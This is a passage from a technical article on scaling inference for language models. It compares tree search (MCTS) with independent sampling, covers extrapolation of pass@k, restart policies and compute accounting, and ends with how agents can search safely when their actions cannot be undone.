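Kazdan and colleagues fit α and β to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They identify several faults in the older approach, which fits a straight line to coverage on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large k, beyond the range of the data. In their tests, the straight line sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

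They also changed how samples are distributed across problems. Attempts on easy problems reveal little about coverage at high k, so their program always samples the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties by fewest attempts. On problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, the combined method's estimates were closer to the true coverage than those of the earlier methods.

Such predictions work well when they extrapolate to only a few more runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used two runs each of 16 models to predict the share of coding problems that a model would solve in five out of five runs. The Beta fit was off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with about 34 points when all problems were assumed to have the same success rate.

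Long extrapolations are much less reliable. A problem with no successes in 16 attempts might be impossible, or it might have p = 0.01, which would still produce 16 failures in a row 85% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, a problem with p = 0.01 would almost certainly be solved, while an impossible one never would. Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The results of n attempts per problem determine coverage for up to n attempts, but usually not beyond, however many problems there are, so testing more problems at 16 attempts each can't replace testing some of them at 1,000.

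Recorded attempts from *Large Language Monkeys* show how uncertain these estimates can be. In four combinations of model and task, a range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts was compatible with the pattern of successes in 16. The highest compatible rate was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest, depending on the combination. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the mathematics problems narrowed to about 3%. A Beta fit gives a single prediction in each case only because it assumes the shape of the curve. On the school-level word problems, it underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 under one way of treating rare successes.

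Singh and Singh also give limits that need no assumption about the shape. If a share R of the problems remains unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number of attempts k lies between R^(k/n) and R. With 30% unsolved after 16 attempts, the share unsolved after 64 is between 0.8% and 30%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is too wide for planning a budget, and the extra precision of any much narrower forecast must come from its assumptions.

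### Repeated attempts on open problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical questions, many of which are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 of his questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so the verifier is close to exact.

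In the benchmark run, five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, the model solved five problems. The compute cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run alone.

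| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | no solution |

Epoch AI keeps the 3% as the model's score because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. Five out of 68 is not a pass@k result, since k, the budget and the agent all varied.

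The table also shows that the model solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. This is a fair figure for working through the whole list once, but it doesn't mean that $10,000 would probably solve any particular problem. Over all attempts, the cost was about $44,000 for each problem solved. A few failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem, because three failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as high as 63%.

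Even the fixed-budget result needed a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed one success from the score, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. They acknowledge that the model might have paced its work differently if it had been shown its true remaining budget.

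Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The page separates solutions from the benchmark run, from Epoch AI's other attempts and from outsiders. The outside solutions show that these problems were solvable, but we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts failed.

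### When to stop a run and start again

The cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold between attempts. When runs vary this much, it may be better to abandon a slow one and start again, because it may be building on a bad early step.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) analysed this in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time, much like a search with an exact verifier. Suppose a program restarts whenever a run reaches a time limit t. Its average total time until success is

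average time per run, counting no run beyond t / chance that a run succeeds within t

If someone knows the distribution of run times, the best policy is to choose the t that minimises this ratio and use it for every run.

The gain can be very large when run times are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long runs are rare but too common to ignore. Suppose the chance that a run takes longer than t minutes is 1/√t, for t of at least 1. Half the runs then finish within four minutes, but 10% take more than 100 minutes and 1% take more than 10,000, about a week. These long runs make the average infinite. If unfinished runs are stopped after four minutes and restarted, each run lasts three minutes on average and succeeds half the time, so the average total time is 3/0.5 = 6 minutes. Even a badly chosen limit of 100 minutes brings the average total time down to about 21 minutes. Running four copies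 in parallel and stopping at the first success would take two minutes on average, or eight minutes of computing time.

Restarts make no difference if a run is just as likely to finish in the next minute however long it has lasted. They do harm when a run builds up useful work, which a restart throws away. The six solutions to problem 74 cost $159 on average. If Epoch AI had stopped every attempt at $100, only two of the six would have succeeded, and the cost per solution would have risen to about $266. Six attempts with varying set-ups are weak evidence, but they show why it helps to check the recorded run times before setting a limit.

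For cases where nobody knows the distribution, Luby and colleagues proposed a fixed schedule of limits:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

These 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. If the best possible policy takes an average time of L, this schedule takes at most a constant times L · log L, and no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor. With language models, the unit of length should be long enough to finish at least one solution. Otherwise the runs of length 1, about half of the first 15, can't succeed.

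### One large tree or several small ones

A tree search with 100 finished solutions has not made 100 independent attempts, because many of the solutions share their first steps. To see how much this matters, suppose 25% of the first steps that a model proposes can lead to a solution, and 8% of the completions from such a step are correct. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, as in the first example. The chance of at least one correct solution among 100 depends on how they share their first steps:

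| Arrangement of 100 completions | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 independent attempts | 86.7% |
| Five trees, each with four first steps and five completions per step | 83.2% |
| One tree with four first steps and 25 completions per step | 62.8% |
| One tree with a single first step | 25.0% |

The third arrangement is worth about 49 independent attempts and the last about 14. Levi proposes a formula for this "effective number of independent trials", in which attempt number i counts as i^(−κ) of an attempt. With κ = 0.5, 100 attempts would count as 18.6. Because κ has to be estimated from data, the formula can only describe a tree search after the fact.

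The table assumes that each tree divides its completions evenly, whereas MCTS would shift them towards the first steps that score well. But even perfect selection fails if all of a tree's first steps are bad, which happens 32% of the time with four first steps (0.75⁴). The success rate with four first steps therefore can't exceed 68.4%, which is still below the result for independent attempts. With 20 first steps the limit rises to 99.7%, so a good scorer would almost always have a good first step to select. Adding children at the root is thus an alternative to starting new trees, provided that the new children really differ.

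One large tree works better than several small ones when good partial work is rare and the scorer can recognise it. If only one attempt in 50 completes the first half of a proof, it makes sense to keep that half and try many endings. Several small trees are safer when the scorer is unreliable, because a misleading early score affects only one of them.

The choice can be made by experiment. Let F(B) be the chance that one tree solves a given problem with budget B. Splitting the budget among m trees gives a chance of

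1 − (1 − F(B/m))^m

Suppose a tree of 128 rounds solves a problem half the time. If a tree of 32 rounds solves it 20% of the time, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four small trees will solve it, so running the four is better. If the small tree succeeds only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 34% and the large tree is better.

F differs from problem to problem, so putting benchmark averages into this formula would repeat the mistake from the beginning of this section. One can instead run eight small trees on each of a few dozen problems, calculate pass@4 with the unbiased formula and compare it with the share solved by one large tree. Four small trees should together use as many tokens as the large one. Matching the number of rounds may not achieve this, since rounds in deep and shallow trees may use different numbers of tokens. The method of Kazdan and colleagues assumes that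 every attempt is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success, so it also works when each attempt is a whole tree, but not when the attempts are nodes within one tree.

### What to report

In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people rarely publish an AI system's failures on open problems, while successes spread widely. Readers therefore can't work out a success rate from announcements alone. A database that recorded attempts on Erdős problems showed that only 1% to 2% succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

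A useful report gives the number of attempts on each problem, including problems that no attempt solved. It also gives the limit on each attempt and the total cost of all attempts, since the successful run may account for only a tiny part of that cost. Attempts that ended because of a technical fault belong in a separate count. Adamczewski and Bloom state that they exclude such attempts from their totals.

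The rule for selecting an answer matters just as much. "Solved with 100 attempts" could mean that at least one of the 100 was correct, that a test suite picked out a correct one, or that a majority vote chose it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt and the share solved by majority vote differed by more than 40 points on the same samples. Any figure for more attempts than the team made is a forecast, and the report should name the statistical model used to produce it.

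The stopping rule can also bias the estimated success rate. Suppose a team stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is 2%, the reported rates would average about 8% over many such experiments, because those that happen to succeed early report rates far above 2%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this bias.

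## Deciding whether tree search is worth its cost

Tree search usually gives better answers than a single attempt, but it uses much more computation, and using the same computation for independent attempts would also improve the answers. Wei and colleagues note that MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer and always takes the most likely token. We can't tell from that comparison whether the tree itself helped. A fair test would compare tree search with independent attempts using the same model, scorer and total computation, including the scorer's computation.

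### Counting the whole cost

Papers often measure a search in nodes, rounds or generated tokens, none of which include the scorer's work. Wei and colleagues propose a formula that does:

C_total ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

P_policy is the number of parameters in the model that writes the solutions, and T_policy is the number of tokens it processes. P_eval and T_eval are the same quantities for the model that scores them, and C_verify is the compute used to run tests or a proof checker. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

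In an example with invented numbers, the model and the scorer have 8 billion parameters each, the problem statement is 200 tokens long, and a solution has eight steps of 100 tokens. Best-of-32 writes 32 full solutions and scores each one once. The tree search creates 200 nodes of one step each, and a process reward model scores every node by reading the problem and all the steps down to that node, an average of 650 tokens per node.

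| | Best-of-32 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 256 | 200 |
| Tokens generated | 25,600 | 20,000 |
| Tokens the scorer reads | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| Total arithmetic operations | 0.92 × 10¹⁵ | 2.40 × 10¹⁵ |

The tree has fewer nodes than best-of-32 has steps, and it generates 22% fewer tokens, but it uses 2.6 times as much computation. That is enough to run best-of-83, so best-of-83 is the baseline the tree has to beat.

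Whether the tree needs less computation than best-of-32 depends on the software. If the scorer caches its intermediate results for text it has already read, it only has to process the new step at each node. The tree's total then falls to 0.64 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 0.82 × 10¹⁵ for best-of-32 with the same caching.

The formula is only a first approximation. It counts input and output tokens equally, although commercial providers usually charge more for output. It also ignores waiting time, which Wei and colleagues list separately. Independent attempts can all run at once, while a tree search has to wait for some scores before it can choose the next branch.

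Published results seldom contain enough information for this calculation. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't compare existing tree-search papers at equal computation, because many omit the reward model's tokens and the papers use models ranging from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) counts the tokens for both generating and scoring candidates, but leaves out the one-off computation needed to prepare the program that decides how much computation to use on each question. That omission is reasonable for a system that will answer many questions, but not for one that will run only a few times.

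A comparison should also cover several budgets, because with an imperfect scorer, accuracy may rise at first and then fall as the budget grows. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out that earlier studies showed that more search can help but didn't determine when it stops helping.

### What controlled comparisons have found

In 2024, *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) observed that MCTS often needed dozens of times more generated tokens than simpler methods, because many paths in the tree serve only to estimate values and never become part of an answer. (That paper was introducing a cheaper tree search of its own.)

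The same year, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation. The researchers trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise wrong answers or to score individual steps, and used it on 500 competition mathematics problems. They drew 2,048 answers to every question and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty for that model. For each level, they then picked the method and settings that worked best on one part of the questions and tested them on the other.

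Revision tended to help with easier questions, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder questions were more likely to need many separate attempts or a search guided by a process reward model. On the most difficult questions, extra computation helped very little. With revisions, adapting the method to the question's difficulty outperformed best-of-n while using a quarter of the computation. With search, it came close to the same reduction in computation at some budgets.

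These savings leave out the computation needed to estimate how difficult a question is. Drawing 2,048 answers to decide how to use a budget of perhaps 64 would make no sense in practice. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the answers drawn for the estimate could also serve as part of the search. Their result is a good reason to treat easy and hard questions differently, but it doesn't show that a deployed system would use a quarter of the computation.

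They also gave the small model extra computation at answering time and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. At equal total computation, the small model often did better if the system would answer relatively few questions over its lifetime. With a heavier workload, it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. So a team considering a large search should also try a stronger model without search.

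Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested tree search with small budgets. They used two methods that appeared earlier, the parallel MCTS from *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search* and the method from *Chopping Trees* that merges similar nodes. They ran both on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem. The table gives the percentage of 500 competition problems for which the search finished at least one answer, right or wrong.

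| Search and model | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS, 3B | 29.4 | 52.2 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| MCTS, 8B | 26.0 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| Merging, 3B | 68.8 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Merging, 8B | 67.4 | 76.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

With a limit of 3,000 tokens, MCTS used them all exploring and finished no answer for more than 70% of the problems. With the 3B model, it got 23.4% of all the problems right, or about four out of five of those it answered. At 10,000 tokens, its accuracy rose to 45.5%.

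The merging search had the opposite weakness. It found answers early but used only about 2,000 tokens however large the budget was, because merging permanently deletes branches and eventually leaves nothing to expand. At the smallest budget, the 3B model's searches ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 school-level problems. Mahila and colleagues suggest that a small model represents different ideas with more similar numbers, so a similarity threshold that works for a larger model merges too many branches in a small one.

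These budgets were approximate because the software checked the limit only after each batch of new nodes. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, MCTS used around 4,000. More importantly, the experiment didn't include independent sampling, so it can show how the two searches fail but not whether either is worth using.

### A tree against repeated sampling on a fixed token budget

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, did include that baseline. They tested each method with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. Every method used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model and returned the finished answer with the highest score. The problems were those at the hardest level of MATH500 and all 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three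 budgets.

| Model and problems | One greedy answer | Repeated sampling | Plain MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 26.7 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

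Repeated sampling beat plain MCTS in five of the six rows. For Llama on MATH500, it gained 20 points over a single greedy answer, while plain MCTS gained nearly 17. The budget mattered too. With Qwen3-32B on MATH500, MCTS trailed 70.4% to 76.6% at 10,000 tokens but led 79.1% to 76.6% at 30,000.

The repeated-sampling runs also help explain the results of Mahila and colleagues. The 8B Llama produced one finished answer to an AIME problem about every 1,600 tokens. For most of the easier problems on which MCTS finished nothing, a budget of 3,000 tokens would therefore probably have been enough for at least one ordinary attempt.

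Budget-guided MCTS, the method that Miyamoto and colleagues propose, addresses this by changing its behaviour as tokens run out. Let ρ be the share of the budget that remains. The search multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ:

bonus = ρ · c · P · √(ln N / n)

Here n and N are the numbers of nodes in the child's and parent's subtrees. The search also adds (1 − ρ) · d / D to the score of every unfinished node, where d is the node's depth and D is the average depth of the finished answers so far. With a quarter of the budget left, exploration bonuses are a quarter of their normal size, and a node at half the average depth gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The score for adding a new child is the mean of the existing children's scores plus ρ times their variance, so variation in those scores favors adding children mainly early in the search.

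This beat repeated sampling in all six rows, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. On AIME, 3.9 points is between two and three problems. The depth bonus may not contribute much. On MATH500, removing only the bonus raised the average score from 43.4% to 44.8% with Llama and lowered it from 69.1% to 68.0% with Qwen2.5-7B.

The budget counted only the tokens of the model writing the solutions. Plain and budget-guided MCTS called the reward model after every step, while repeated sampling called it once per finished solution. Plain MCTS lost most of these comparisons even though its extra scoring was not counted. Budget-guided MCTS won them, but its lead might shrink or disappear if the scoring were counted. Miyamoto and colleagues leave that calculation for future work.

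Their physics results look much better for tree search. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain MCTS reached 23.7% and repeated sampling 14.7%. But the program scored each unfinished node by running five rollouts and comparing them with the correct answer, which nobody can do on a new problem. The experiment is best read as showing how much tree search could gain from a very good scorer.

AB-MCTS did slightly better than repeated sampling on programming problems in the tests by Misaki and colleagues, but it did worse here. With Llama on MATH500, it scored 32.6% against 42.7%. Miyamoto and colleagues attribute this to smaller budgets and less informative feedback, since a reward model returns a single number while a test suite shows which inputs failed. Their reward model also scored most nodes near 0 or 1, which helps discard bad branches but does little to rank the good ones.

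### What search adds to models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write long reasoning before answering. Such a model might solve an equation wrongly, find the error when it substitutes its answer back in, and return to the faulty line. This is a search within a single text, in which the model proposes steps, evaluates them and chooses where to return, without a tree or visit counts.

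An explicit tree can still add a scorer with information the model lacks, such as the result of a long simulation. It can also start each branch without the ideas discarded in other branches, whereas in one long attempt those ideas stay in the model's context and the model may return to them. Several branches can also run at the same time. But if the scorer is just another model of similar ability, its judgement may not be much better than the reasoning model's own.

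The budget comparisons above provide little evidence about this. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used up a large part of the token budget. The grid-puzzle experiment by Misaki and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence. It used o4-mini, a reasoning model, and AB-MCTS had only a small lead over repeated sampling.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* reports larger gains from MCTS. Xuan Zhang and colleagues tested two small models they had trained to solve mathematics problems with code, in responses of up to 18,000 tokens. When Qwen3-4B generated 16 independent responses per problem, an average of 52.0% were correct. With ordinary MCTS, 59.7% of its 16 finished solutions were correct. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.6% to 27.5%.

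Those figures come from unequal budgets. In a separate test of token use on 60 problems, MCTS with Qwen3-4B generated 81 million tokens for 960 solutions, or about 84,000 tokens per solution. If independent responses stayed within the 18,000-token limit from training, the search used at least 4.7 times as many tokens per solution. That would be enough for 75 independent responses per problem instead of 16.

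The scoring also makes the gain hard to interpret. The search had no access to correct answers, so it gave +1 to solutions that agreed with the current majority and −1 to the rest. This steers later rounds towards the majority answer. Suppose 10 of 16 independent responses to a problem are right. Their average accuracy is 62.5%, but a majority vote already gets the problem right. Steering the search towards that answer might raise the average to 80% without solving any new problems. Zhang and colleagues don't report the proper comparison, which is with a majority vote over about 75 independent responses.

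The same procedure can make results worse if the majority is wrong. MCTS lowered the average from 30.5% to 27.4% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained on worked examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. Some of this drop may come from searches that reached their limit of 128 rounds, because each missing solution counted as wrong. On questions that required looking up documents, MCTS improved on a single greedy answer by only about half a point, though those models had gone through reinforcement learning.

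Some evidence suggests that explicit search helps small reasoning models, but no study has cleanly shown that it beats independent long attempts that use the same amount of compute.

### Training on solutions found by search

A search may also be worth its cost as a source of training data. The usual loop has four stages:

1. Search: run a tree search on many problems that have known answers or an exact verifier.
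2. Filter: keep the solutions that pass, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Train: teach the language model to produce the solutions that remain, and train the reward model on the values in the trees.
4. Repeat: search again with the improved models, including problems that were too hard before.

A model can be trained on solutions found by tree search, much as AlphaZero learned board games. The search may find solutions the model would rarely write in a single attempt, and training may make them common. If so, later users get better answers without running a search, and the computation spent on the original search is spread over all their questions. The choice of filter matters because, if it checks only the final answer, the model will also learn from solutions that reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

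rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in January 2025, used this loop on small models. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step consists of an explanation and a piece of Python code, and running the code checks the step. The team started with 747,000 mathematics problems and went through the loop four times, generating millions of solutions. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark, above OpenAI's o1-preview, and solved 53.3% of the problems on the AIME. The system also uses tree search when it answers, however, so these scores combine the effect of the training with that of the search.

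Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies a similar loop to formal proofs. It searches for proofs in Lean and trains on the ones Lean accepts. In July 2024 the company announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Some took up to three days. This shows that the loop can work on very hard problems with an exact verifier and a lot of computation, but a contest score doesn't show how much the tree contributed compared with the verifier and the training.

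DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried the loop and gave it up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team prompted the model to divide its answers into small parts, used MCTS with an already trained value model to find answers, and then trained both models on the results. The first of the two reasons it gives for the failure is that a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node. This can leave the model stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its summary of the project.

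The second reason is that the value model guides every step, and a value model that can make such fine distinctions is hard to train. AlphaGo improved because its value model kept getting better, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that search can still improve answers if a good value model already exists, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains difficult.

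The quality of the checks is a more likely explanation than the size of the search space for why rStar-Math succeeded and DeepSeek's attempt failed. rStar-Math ran code at each step and AlphaProof had Lean, while DeepSeek relied on a learned value model to steer the search. The size of the search space can't fully explain the difference, because rStar-Math also searches through text. The explanation based on checks is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The projects also differed in their models, data and computation, and DeepSeek's account describes only one unsuccessful project.

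### Trees against groups of independent samples

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no tree. For each problem, the model writes a group of independent answers. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token of a right answer gets a credit of +0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25. A good first step therefore gets negative credit if the answer later goes wrong.

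A tree can give credit to individual steps. Suppose four of the eight answers branch off from step A and four from step B, and both right answers come from A. Step A has a value of 0.5 and B has a value of 0. Subtracting the overall average of 0.25 gives them credits of +0.25 and −0.25, so A gets positive credit even in answers that went wrong later. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds such trees during training, with 256 tokens per node and up to 16,384 tokens per solution, or around 64 steps. In its tests of node lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer nodes made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

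Better credit should speed up learning, but the gains so far are small. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models with DAPO (a variant of GRPO), ordinary MCTS, and LPC-MCTS, their version with learned visit counts. They also tried DAPO with an extra reward for uncertain steps, to encourage exploration. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions on five sets of competition problems, first with independent responses and then with ordinary MCTS at answering time.

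| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, independent | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | Qwen3-4B, independent | Qwen3-4B, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| DAPO with exploration reward | 23.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 22.3 | 27.8 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| LPC-MCTS | 24.3 | 29.0 | 54.0 | 63.8 |

When the models answered without a tree, training with ordinary MCTS beat DAPO by 0.7 and 1.3 points, but DAPO with the exploration reward did at least as well as ordinary MCTS. LPC-MCTS scored highest, but it led the best version of DAPO by only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, that best version used a different exploration reward and scored 53.8%. Differences of this size could easily change from one training run to the next.

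Training with tree search helped more when the model also used tree search to answer, perhaps because it had practised the kind of search it would later run. In that setting, ordinary MCTS training beat DAPO by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B but by only 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. There is therefore more reason to train with MCTS if the finished system will use it than if the model will answer directly.

Like the comparisons at answering time, this one doesn't establish that the methods used equal compute. Zhang and colleagues report 100 training steps for each method, but don't show that a step with a tree used as many tokens as a step with independent samples. They also gave DAPO a small extra reward for using tools. Their introduction cites two similar findings from 2026: tree-based training brought only modest gains over GRPO, and methods such as TreePO performed about as well as GRPO and its variants.

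Groups of independent samples are the sensible starting point for training a model to solve mathematics problems. Tree search becomes more attractive when correct solutions are so rare that a group would contain none. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score the same, and the problem gives GRPO no training signal. Tree search might still reach a solution if good partial work can be identified. Lean can be used for this, as in AlphaProof, and so can executable steps, as in rStar-Math.

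### Choosing a tree, separate attempts or one long attempt

Tree search is most promising for long solutions in which a scorer can recognise good partial work. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) compared several searches on tasks of different depth. On school-level word problems and the Game of 24, which need few steps, MCTS gained a little from wider trees, but mainly because it used more tokens. The methods differed much more clearly on logic problems with up to 15 steps and a text-generation task with 64. The token budget also has to be large enough for the search to finish many solutions. Plain MCTS did badly at 3,000 tokens and, with Qwen3-32B on MATH500, overtook repeated sampling only at 20,000. Tree search also suits programs with a reliable, graded test, because every node can be a complete solution, as in Google's search over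 scientific programs, described in the next section.

Independent sampling is the better choice for short solutions, small budgets and weak scorers, and it is the easiest to run in parallel. Chen and colleagues found no significant advantage for tree search when real models did the scoring, and Cinquin and colleagues found none for MCTS over best-of-8. Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking or a small majority vote when scores are only weakly related to correctness, or when scoring would take up most of the computation. If even independent attempts keep producing the same few ideas, a tree will probably do the same and split its visits among duplicate branches.

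One long attempt works well when a model has been trained to check and revise its own work and its first idea is usually close to correct. Snell and colleagues found this with a model they had trained to revise. Without such training, asking a model to think longer achieves little. When Miyamoto and colleagues had ordinary models keep refining a single answer, accuracy on MATH500 rose by at most two points over greedy decoding, and accuracy on AIME fell for all three models. For easy questions, Wei and colleagues warn that a large budget mostly produces "overthinking", so a single short answer may be enough.

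These conditions often overlap, and a small trial is more reliable than a general rule. The trial can use 100 problems that resemble the real ones, with the same total budget for each method, including scoring, and one fixed rule for choosing the final answer. The most informative problems are those that only one method solves. If tree search alone solves eight and independent sampling alone solves four, tree search is ahead by four percentage points. But two equally good methods would split twelve such problems at least that unevenly 39% of the time, so this lead isn't a good enough reason to build and maintain a tree search.

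## Using tree search in agents that act

Going back to an earlier node is easy when the tree contains only text, but an agent also changes things outside the text, such as files, forms and other people's inboxes. It has to undo those changes before it can try a second option, so how well it can undo them limits how much of the tree it can explore.

### Returning to an earlier state

One method is to save a snapshot of the environment at every node and restore it when the search returns to that node. For a coding agent, the snapshot can be a commit in a version-control system such as Git, which records the contents of every file. A virtual machine snapshot can also save the contents of memory. Restoring a snapshot brings back the saved state exactly, but it can't undo changes outside the program's control, such as an entry the agent wrote to a database on another company's server.

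A program that can't take snapshots can return to a node by resetting the environment and replaying the actions that led there. This requires storing only a list of actions, but replay takes longer for deeper nodes. If a reset takes 10 seconds and an action takes 3, returning to a node five steps deep takes 25 seconds, and twenty such returns take more than eight minutes. Replay also works only if the same actions have the same effects. A shop may have sold its last kettle in the meantime, or changed the order of its search results so that the third link leads somewhere else. The program can detect such changes by comparing the page it reaches with the one it recorded.

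In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) returned to earlier states by resetting the environment and replaying earlier actions. They found that the browser's back button, though simpler to use, can lose the scroll position and any text already typed into a form.

The remaining method is to predict an action's effects without carrying it out, as RAP did with its blocks. The agent doesn't act until the search is over, so the tree can include even a purchase. But errors accumulate. If each prediction is right 95% of the time, a path has a 77% chance of being entirely right after five steps and a 60% chance after ten. A model also has no access to some of the facts that matter, such as whether an item is in stock. Koh and colleagues suggest training a predictive model for web agents as future work.

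### What a search can try in an online shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue kettle for under $40. The actions available to it differ in how easily the program can reverse them:

| Action | Can the search try it? | What happens on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, filtering, opening a product page | Yes | The program loads the earlier page |
| Putting a kettle in the basket | Usually | The program removes it, though the shop may have reserved it for a while |
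| Changing the saved delivery address | Only if the program recorded the old one | The program enters the old address again |
| Applying a single-use discount code | Not safely | The shop may count the code as used |
| Placing the order | No | Cancelling is a new transaction, which may fail or cost money |
| Sending the seller a question | No | The seller may already have read it |

An action counts as a trial only if the search can discard its result. An agent that compares three kettles by ordering each one has bought all three. Sending a message is similar, because a follow-up asking the seller to ignore it doesn't make them forget it.

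The safest design ends the tree just before the irreversible step. A leaf can be a state where the right kettle is in the basket and the order page is open, and the scorer can compare the basket with the request. When the search ends, the agent places one order, preferably after the user confirms it.

Koh and colleagues propose enforcing such a limit on unfamiliar sites with a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and stops the search from expanding them. It would have to be very accurate, because a search carries out many actions that the agent would never have chosen. Suppose 2% of the proposed actions are irreversible and the classifier catches 95% of those. It then misses one irreversible action for every thousand actions proposed, and a search that carries out 100 actions has about a 10% chance of doing something it can't undo. On a known site, a fixed rule that blocks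 the order button is more reliable.

This problem is worse with best-of-n. If the scorer grades only finished attempts, an agent that makes ten attempts to buy a kettle places ten orders. So the usual advice to start with independent attempts doesn't hold for agents whose tasks end in an irreversible action, unless every attempt also stops before that action.

### Language Agent Tree Search

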